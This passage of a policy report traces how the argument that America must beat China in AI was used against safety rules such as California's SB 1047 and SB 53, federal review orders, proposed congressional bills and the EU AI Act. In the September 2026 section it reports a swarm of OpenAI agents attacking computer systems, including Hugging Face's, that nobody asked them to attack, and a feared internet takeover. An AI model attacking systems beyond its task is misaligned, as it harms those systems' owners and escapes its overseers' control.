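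The concern about open models was more serious. If Meta had feared lawsuits over what other people did with its free models, it might have stopped publishing them, and developers who relied on them might have turned to Chinese ones. Wiener tried to prevent this with amendments that limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control and made anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a model responsible for the result. California never enacted SB 1047, and Chinese developers still took the lead in open-weight models, though the bill might have made that happen sooner.

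### OpenAI's claim that security belongs to Washington

OpenAI made a different security argument when it opposed SB 1047 on 21 August 2024. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that AI's implications for "U.S. competitiveness and national security" required that regulation of frontier models "be shaped and implemented at the federal level". It argued that the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was best left to bodies such as the National Security Council, the Commerce Department and the defence and intelligence agencies. It said that if states competed with the federal government for the few people who understand these risks, they would "dilute the already limited expertise".

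This claim is about who should regulate, and someone who thinks China poses no threat could accept it. OpenAI also took the danger of mass-casualty weapons seriously, treating them as a matter for the National Security Council, while NetChoice and its allies called them an "entirely theoretical" concern for AI law. Both wanted a veto, but a governor who believed OpenAI about the danger would have had to reject NetChoice's main reason for a veto.

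OpenAI mentioned China once, in a separate sentence, writing that a "clear federal framework" would help the United States "maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China". The company was saying that federal regulation would help the country compete. Something like the race argument appears only later in the letter. OpenAI warned, without estimating the delay, that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and it asked for federal policies "rather than state ones" to protect "America's AI edge".

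Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports that Wiener replied the same day, saying OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of his bill. He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state officials enforcing the safety plans but did not say that the plans themselves were unworkable. Its point about scarce experts had some merit as an objection to the new agency in Wiener's early drafts, but by the time OpenAI wrote, he had replaced that agency with a nine-member board and left enforcement to the attorney general.

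Wiener could also cite endorsements of SB 1047 from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had directed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence. Their support shows that people with defence experience disagreed about the bill, though it doesn't prove that the bill would have made the country safer.

The weakness in OpenAI's position was that no binding federal law existed to take the place of SB 1047. OpenAI pointed to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, voluntary commitments and bills in Congress. Wiener said he would welcome one strong federal law but did not expect it. Five months later, President Trump revoked Biden's order. Passing SB 1047 also would not have stopped Congress from regulating AI itself, since, as Gandhi noted, it could have overridden the bill with a federal law at any time.

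### The letters from Congress

Eight Democratic members of the House of Representatives from California asked the state's governor, also a Democrat, to veto SB 1047. In their letter of 15 August, quoted by GovTech, they wrote that the bill created "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had made much the same case to Wiener a week earlier, in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She thought the science of testing AI was too immature to support legal duties and feared a "pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness", but she did not mention China or defence.

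Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo brought up China on 19 August, in a letter to the speaker of the state Assembly. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote that the United States led China in AI but that the lead was "by no means guaranteed", so legislators had to be careful not to harm American innovation. They judged the bill "adverse to the national interest" even after Wiener's amendments. Like OpenAI, they also appealed to federal responsibility, arguing that only the federal government can negotiate international agreements on AI.

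The two also questioned whether the bill would prevent attacks. They wanted federal controls on the physical tools needed to make a biological weapon, to stop someone from building one with a model's help. California could not stop a developer in another state from publishing a dangerous model that Californians could then download. This objection is stronger than the one about China because it concerns how much the bill would have improved safety. But it counts against state laws specifically, and supports a national rule on the same subject.

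Gandhi replied that the members were obstructing California while Congress was in gridlock. He also corrected Lofgren's claim that the bill required companies to follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. He said the bill contained no such requirement, and that the federal standards institute had published guidance in July. His letter overreached in places, for instance in arguing from a poll that showed 77% support among likely voters, since a bill's popularity does not show that it will work.

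### What Newsom's veto message said

Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for vetoing SB 1047. First, the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. Second, its standards did not depend on how people used a model, so it would apply strict standards to a large system's most basic functions as well as to its high-risk uses. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement".

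Newsom never mentioned China or any other foreign rival, the armed forces, or an American lead in AI. He did mention national security, but to disagree with those who thought that California had no role in regulating the "potential national security implications of this technology". He said that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He thus rejected OpenAI's main argument, although OpenAI got the result it wanted.

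On the public record, the race argument did not defeat SB 1047. The objection that seems to have mattered was that the science was immature, which Lofgren had pressed all summer. When she welcomed the veto, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she repeated that AI rules should rest on empirical data and belonged at the federal level. Newsom had accepted only the first point. But a veto message contains only the reasons a governor chooses to give. Newsom may have been moved by the race argument in private, or he may have cared most about the companies in his state, whose success he praised in the message's third paragraph.

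### The laws that passed

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, as the law is called, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they handle serious risks. Wiener left out most of what opponents had attacked in the vetoed bill.

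| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan, made public | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Customer checks by computing providers | Yes | No |

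The duties kept in Wiener's second bill had drawn little criticism in 2024. Lofgren and Eshoo had praised the whistleblower protections and the public reporting. Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about whistleblowers in their lengthy letters against SB 1047, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The second bill therefore contained little that the race argument could be used against.

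Opponents of California's AI safety bill, SB 53, used the national security argument. In August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European safety agreements instead of imposing separate state rules. He suggested that it would have been much harder for the United States to win the space race if state rules had held back California's aerospace and technology companies. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

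New York narrowed its RAISE Act in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Leading the Future, an industry-funded super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates), said that such bills would undermine national security and help China win. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it to be closer to California's law. The resulting law deals with safety plans and incident reports and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

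Illinois followed with its own transparency law, SB 315, which both OpenAI and Anthropic supported in May 2026. Less than two years earlier, OpenAI had told Wiener that frontier models needed federal regulation instead of a patchwork of state laws. But a company that already complies with California's law loses little from a third law of the same kind.

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, an idea California had earlier dropped.

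### Stopping the states from Washington

Opponents of state laws had meanwhile taken the argument to Congress. On 22 May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. The moratorium would have blocked rules on deepfakes and automated hiring decisions as well as catastrophic risk, so its supporters needed a justification that applied to all of them.

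One argument for the moratorium on state AI laws was competition with China. Senator Cruz, who managed the provision in the Senate, presented it as part of winning the AI race. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said it would create a single national standard and let American companies develop technology for the military without interference from state politicians. But the moratorium contained no national standard, and no state law then in force required developers to test frontier models for the dangers that California's SB 1047 addressed.

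Much of the resistance came from Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove the moratorium, and forty attorneys general from both parties had already done so. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it, saying it would let technology companies exploit children, artists and conservatives. These critics argued that states must be able to protect their residents when Congress has not, and mostly did not challenge the claim about China.

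On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The count overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. The White House and the majority party in both chambers backed the race argument, but that was not enough to keep fifty senators behind a provision that also threatened state laws on child safety.

Supporters tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws, using the annual defence bill. Trump wrote in November that without one federal standard, China would easily catch up with the United States. The defence bill suited the security argument, but supporters chose it mainly because few members will vote against one. Thirty-six attorneys general and some Republicans objected, and House leaders left preemption out of the final text in December.

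Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that described AI as a race against adversaries and said American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to withhold certain federal funds from states that kept burdensome ones. He also directed officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, replied that Congress could preempt a state legislature but an executive order could not. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and California's audit bills followed in September.

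In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, revived preemption in a more modest form with a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. The shorter period limits the damage if Congress gets its own rules wrong, but three years is a long time in AI. SB 1047 was introduced only a little over two years before the draft. Congress has not enacted the draft, and Trahan's later bill would leave stronger state laws in force.

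## How has the argument been used against federal oversight in Washington?

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was the closest thing to a federal safety rule that American developers had faced. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require companies to report the training of very large models and share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

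Trump repealed Biden's AI order in one line of an order that cancelled dozens of Biden's policies, and he gave no reason specific to AI. The Republican platform had promised the repeal on the grounds that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Three days after the repeal, Trump signed a second order. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that this order told agencies to develop a plan to sustain America's global dominance in AI. The order named national security as one purpose of that dominance but did not mention China. AI companies did mention China when the White House asked for their advice on the plan.

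### What the companies asked for in 2025

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sent comments on the upcoming AI Action Plan in March 2025. OpenAI emphasized China the most. It wrote that DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had alarmed American investors that January, showed that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

OpenAI attached this warning to two requests for lighter rules. It wanted relief from state AI laws for companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government, arguing that China would otherwise benefit while American firms struggled with "overly burdensome state laws". It also wanted the freedom to train models on copyrighted material, and said the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use such data and Americans could not. Only the first request concerned safety rules, since the second was about what AI companies owe to authors and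 publishers.

Google's comments relied more on the general idea of a "global AI competition". Besides preemption, Google asked for copyright exceptions, faster approval of energy projects and export controls that would burden American cloud companies less. It also argued that the business that deploys a model is often better placed than the developer to manage the risks. This argument concerns liability, and its merits don't depend on China's AI industry.

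Anthropic used the rivalry mainly to argue for a larger government role. It wanted tighter controls on chip exports, better security at AI laboratories and more federal capacity to test powerful models, both foreign and American, for national security risks. It asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the small federal body that tested models under agreements with their developers. Part of its evidence was that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of Anthropic's test questions about biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic did not ask for a law requiring developers to submit their models for testing.

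All three companies appealed to foreign competition, but only OpenAI and Google used it to ask for relief from AI laws. OpenAI's proposal also allowed for federal testing under a voluntary bargain that would give the government some access to models and the companies protection from state regulation.

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, included a promise to remove "red tape". It also assigned the Commerce Department's renamed safety institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. Developers' cooperation with CAISI remained voluntary.

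Anthropic had less success on chips. When the administration reversed some of its controls on semiconductor sales to China that year, security experts and former officials from Trump's first term called the move "a strategic misstep" in a letter quoted by Phenomenal World (2025). In December, testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. The administration's decision makes more sense if it took winning to mean getting the world to build on American technology than if it valued every month of the lead.

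### The order Trump would not sign

By the spring of 2026 the White House was preparing testing that went beyond CAISI's. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and had limited its release for fear that criminals would use it to attack critical infrastructure. Officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order in response. Under the draft, companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support.

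Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but he postponed it indefinitely while company executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, quotes his explanation to reporters. Trump said that he disliked certain aspects of the order and that the United States was leading China and everybody else, adding, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". He did not say which aspects he meant or how much delay they would cause.

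David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March, had called Trump that day to object. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both develop advanced models, made similar calls. Sacks had attended official briefings on the order earlier in the week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. Kahn, citing *Politico*, writes that Sacks told Trump that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing system in practice and slow the release of new models, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory.

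The race argument was a weak objection to the draft itself, because a company that thought a 90-day review too burdensome could have refused it. Sacks had a better case in objecting to what the scheme might become, because a company may find it hard to refuse a government that is a large customer and controls its exports. The White House was already stopping Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, although no law required Anthropic to get its approval. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had suggested a week earlier that the administration would set up a system like the one for approving drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him.

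The calls also don't represent all of Trump's coalition. That same week, more than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter from the conservative group Humans First urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. Their request went further than the order would have.

### What changed in twelve days

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, reports that it lets the government review powerful new models for national security risks for up to 30 days before launch. Companies still decide whether to take part, so the clearest change from the draft is that the review is two-thirds shorter.

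This might matter to Sacks because he estimates the American lead at six to nine months. If a review delayed a model for the review's full length and Chinese developers lost no time, a 90-day review would use up a third to a half of that lead, and a 30-day review a ninth to a sixth. These are upper limits, since developers can keep working during a review.

Shortening the review from 90 days to 30 did little to address Sacks's other objection, since a later president could make either one compulsory just as easily. If the race argument influenced Trump, it led to a shorter review and a twelve-day delay, but the principle remained that security agencies should see the most powerful models before the public does.

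On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control letter. The resulting ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted a couple of weeks, according to Garekar, who points out that the White House had to use export law because the country had no AI safety law. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit a newer model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. Within two weeks of choosing a brief, voluntary review over a longer one, officials had taken leading American products off the market, a greater interruption than most safety rules would cause.

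Five Democratic senators used competition with China to argue for regulation. In a letter before a White House meeting with AI companies on 4 August, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner asked the administration what standards it used to judge a model dangerous, what legal authority it had, which agencies decided and how a company could appeal. They wrote that without a consistent policy, customers would have a reason to move to foreign models, including Chinese ones, and businesses that feared a sudden shutdown would avoid building American AI into important work. The administration had just announced that it had finished its framework for voluntary testing, but it did not disclose the contents.

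The senators' claim deserves the same scrutiny as Sacks's. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gioino that companies adopt Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, plans to keep sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analysis to Chinese models that cost much less. Bresnick agreed that Trump's "helter-skelter approach" made the problem worse, but he thought China was unpredictable too, since its officials might cut foreigners off from its best models. Like the opponents of SB 1047, the senators offered no estimate of how far the United States would fall behind. Still, they identified a drawback of having no rules that people making the race argument usually leave out.

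### September 2026: the companies ask to slow down

In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

On 12 September Amodei said the time had come. He gave two reasons in his essay. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet.

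Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic promised to do this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, which would require help from governments. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

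Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement, as did Musk, who had lobbied against a voluntary review less than four months earlier. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that all these companies use, dismissed the risks as overblown.

Trump responded on 13 September. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told reporters the United States led China, that he wanted to keep it that way and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He allowed that "we can put guardrails", but said "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. The next day, in a phone call broadcast at a conference where Huang was speaking, he called the warnings a hoax. He also described the push for a slowdown as a conspiracy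 that benefits China. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media called the push an American strategy to contain China.

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, used the race argument on television the same Sunday. He rejected an "emergency moratorium" on AI development because "China will overlap us", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Amodei had not proposed a moratorium. Johnson did suggest that company leaders meet members of Congress to find "the right balance".

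Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led much of the administration's response to Mythos, and his views on China were already well known. In June he said the biggest AI risk facing the United States was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). About four days before Amodei's essay appeared, he said at an event held by the conservative news site Breitbart that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter". ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also quotes his warning that there would be "no day after tomorrow". These remarks explain why he would be wary of the slowdown proposal, though he was not responding to it.

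On 15 September Bessent told Congress that the country needed more open-source AI to compete with China. He complained that Chinese firms were using distillation, training their own models on the outputs of closed American ones (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). If he was right about distillation, slower frontier AI development in the US would hold back both countries to some extent.

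The race argument was stronger against Amodei's plan than against a month's review. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability. If only American companies slowed down for that long, the delay would exceed the lead Sacks described. The United States could keep its lead only if Chinese developers slowed down too, whether by agreement, because they lacked chips, or because they had fewer American models to copy. Trump and Johnson did not discuss any of these possibilities.

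Sacks instead accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect established companies from newer rivals. He added that a company frightened by its own unreleased models should simply slow down, and that he would support it. But a voluntary delay loses as much time as a compulsory one, so if slowing down would hand China the lead, Sacks had reason to oppose both, unless he expected the companies that did not slow down to keep the country ahead. Trump questioned the companies' motives on other grounds, asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that, strongly implemented, would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His suggestion that the rules might ruin the leading companies is hard to reconcile with Sacks's view that the rules would entrench them.

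In September, elected politicians were using the race argument against the companies that build most of America's frontier models, which makes it hard to attribute the argument to the AI industry alone. But the industry had helped bring the argument to Washington, and some of its members still found it useful. OpenAI had told the White House in 2025 that China would gain from burdensome state laws, and Huang sided with Trump in 2026. It is also easier for a chief executive to endorse a coordinated slowdown in general than to accept a particular law.

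### The administration changes course

Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress in mid-September, with Trump still opposed to regulation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, senators from opposite parties, were pressing their leaders for a vote on an AI bill.

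At the end of September, Trump prepared to meet the heads of the AI companies, and Johnson said the meeting would be about finding a balance (CNA, *Trump's AI meeting with tech CEOs to focus on finding balance*, 2026). On 3 October, Bessent criticised "alarmism" that came without solutions. But he also said that the laboratories must own their risks and that the United States would propose a system under which it and China would warn each other about AI incidents (Stan, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*, 2026).

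A day later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a government task force on advanced AI, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its first job was to reconcile what Curi calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions" in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026). By mid-October the task force had told the laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). It later gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

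In California, opponents had used the China argument against safety rules that typically include incident reports and outside audits. Trump's officials were now demanding both without a statute, though they still believed in the race with China. In November Bessent described a dialogue with Beijing in which the two governments would exchange methods for testing models before release and tell each other about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. Bessent evidently thought the United States could compete with China and still share some safety practices with it.

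Senator Ted Cruz, who managed the failed moratorium on state laws, also combines the two concerns. In September 2025 he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. He has also reportedly been drafting a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. These positions are compatible, because someone who thinks most AI rules slow development too much to be worthwhile can still support rules against a large enough danger, though it is hard to decide which dangers qualify.

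### Three proposals after the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take over in January. By early December, members had put forward three substantial proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

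| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models | Approval required before release | Government can block models it finds unacceptably dangerous |
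| Power to limit the pace of progress | No | No | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill, and its sponsors answered the race argument in advance. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced it, said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and ensure that the country "remains the global leader in AI". Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stressed that it covered only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July version would also have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so it should take up less of developers' time than the other two. It has lost its formal Republican support, but Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte.

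Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest of the three to the "FDA for AI" that Sacks attacked in June, so the same objection applies to it. Schiff signed a letter in August arguing that sudden and unexplained restrictions were already driving customers towards Chinese models, which gives him an answer. Hashim and colleagues observe that his bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, any delay it causes should be compared with the delay developers already face under existing controls. A licensing law might even be faster than a series of improvised orders if it had published standards and deadlines, though it could be slower without them.

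The SAFE AI Act is the most exposed to the race argument. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or the resources that go into them, and require a specified level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could forbid fully automated AI research. Such limits slow development by design, so supporters cannot reply, as Wiener did in California, that the law only holds companies to promises they have already made. They have to argue that AI improving itself without enough supervision endangers the country more than a smaller lead would. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Even so, it is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

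Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill as soon as the new members arrived, its main duties would begin in the middle of 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The delay is also a problem for the bill's opponents, because an estimate that the United States is six to nine months ahead in 2026 is a poor guide to how a rule would affect its lead two years later. Trump will still be president then, and without his signature any of these bills would need two-thirds of both chambers.

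## How has the argument been used in the European Union?

European politicians rarely warn that safety rules would make their countries lose the lead in AI, because Europe is not ahead. In December 2023 President Emmanuel Macron said that Europeans were all far behind the Americans and the Chinese. His government and others fear dependence on foreign models, chips and cloud services that a supplier or its government could withdraw. Europeans saw how that could happen in June 2026, when the American export-control letter to Anthropic took its newest models off the market.

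The fear that foreign suppliers could suddenly cut Europe off is about security, because the danger would disappear if every supplier were completely reliable. Claims about growth usually accompany it, such as the claim that Europe would lose jobs and tax revenue if its AI companies failed. Those losses would occur even with reliable suppliers.

The sovereignty argument also faces a difficulty that the American race argument does not. American safety rules do not bind laboratories in China, but the EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based. To argue that the Act makes Europe more dependent, critics have to show that it hurts European developers more than foreign ones. It may, since the cost of a compliance team is a bigger burden for a company with a few hundred employees than for Google. But the Act puts its heaviest duties on the largest models, which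 are mostly foreign.

### The fight over general-purpose models

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI by use and set strict duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and border control. In June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other companies use to build products.

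Later that month more than 150 European executives, from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed an open letter saying the draft would jeopardise Europe's "competitiveness and technological sovereignty". They expected innovative companies to move abroad, investors to withdraw their money and European productivity to fall behind America's. These are all economic losses, and the executives left readers to infer how they would threaten Europe's sovereignty.

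By the autumn, negotiators for Parliament and the member governments had made progress on a tiered approach, with stricter duties for more powerful models. In November, France, Germany and Italy turned against it, under pressure from their own AI companies, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). In a joint paper, they called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters story published by Inquirer. Companies would choose whether to sign a code, which would then bind them. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first.

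The three governments argued that the risks of AI lie in how people use it rather than in the technology itself. That argument is not about security, and it is doubtful for the most serious dangers. A hospital or bank that builds on a general-purpose model sees only a small part of what the model can do, so the developer can test it much better before release. The governments also wanted European companies to emerge and carry European values into the global race. This is closer to a sovereignty argument, but stating that aim doesn't show that binding rules would defeat it.

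An earlier proposal would have bound only the largest developers, most of them American. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, the three governments worried that exempting smaller European providers would reduce trust in them. This was a surprising concession, because if customers care that much about rules, binding ones might help European developers too.

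The European developers with the most at stake were Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, and Mistral, a Paris company then seven months old. Cédric O, a former French digital minister with a stake in Mistral, warned that the Act could kill the company. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wanted the Act to return to its origins as a product-safety law and regulate applications. Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, made a similar case in Germany. Both companies presented themselves as European alternatives to American suppliers, so politicians worried about dependence had reason to listen even when the companies' arguments were about cost. Other AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November, warning that the Act would be a historic failure if it left out foundation models.

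Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December that kept binding duties in two tiers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The law presumes systemic risk once training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. These duties remain in the current text of the Act, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Developers who break them risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

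France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes to replace binding rules, but the law made them a way to comply. It exempts developers of open-source models without systemic risk from most of the documentation requirements, which suited Mistral. Macron complained within days that Europe would be regulating things it would no longer produce or invent, but all 27 governments approved the text on 2 February 2024.

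Later that month Mistral agreed to distribute its models through Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft agreed to invest €15 million in Mistral. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of Parliament who had worked on the Act, complained that talk of European champions had fooled legislators. The deal doesn't prove that they were fooled, since a company can need an American partner and still want to be independent of it. But Mistral needed customers and computing power, and lighter rules would not have supplied them. Aleph Alpha moved away from building large general-purpose models in September 2024, almost a year before the duties on them took effect. Andrulis said that having a European language model was not enough to make a business. He did not give regulation as the reason, though the prospect of it may have discouraged some investors.

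### The exclusion for defence and national security

Governments were more successful at keeping their armies and intelligence services out of the Act. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems that public bodies or private companies sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The Commission's 2021 draft exempted only systems with an exclusively military purpose. Later that year Slovenia, which then chaired the member governments' negotiations in the Council, proposed exempting national security too. ECNL (2022), a group that defends civic freedoms, objected that the Slovenian text left unclear whether the exemption covered a company that developed a system for armies before any government had ordered it, or an army on a peacekeeping mission. The final wording settles the company's case, because the system's purpose decides whether the Act applies, whoever developed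 it.

France pushed hardest to exclude security and defence from European AI regulation. Its representative told EU ambassadors on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion "must be maintained at all costs", according to minutes obtained by Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) for *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later supported the French position. A source on Parliament's side called the battle "one of the toughest" and said that Parliament lost it.

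The governments argued on legal grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state and that international law already governs armed conflict. Sovereignty in this sense means a state's freedom from EU control rather than independence from American or Chinese suppliers, so the argument would be just as strong if Europe led the world in AI.

The argument was weakest when applied to private companies. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law still applies to telecommunications companies when a government orders them to keep or hand over data for national security. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal analysis, traces the wording of Article 2(3) of the AI Act to the governments' response to that ruling. In 2021 they tried to add a broad exception for companies as well as public bodies to a proposed privacy law. That law never passed, but they got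 almost the same wording into the AI Act.

Maggiore and colleagues warn that police could now use AI surveillance on political protests by citing national security. The Dutch digital rights lawyer Anton Ekker told them that the exceptions would change little in practice, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussels, was less confident, because oversight usually begins only after a violation. Hungary, which in 2025 made taking part in Pride events a crime and used face recognition against protesters, may provide a test. Tech Policy Press' *When national security becomes a shield for evading AI accountability* reports that Hungary had not invoked the national security exception but could easily do so.

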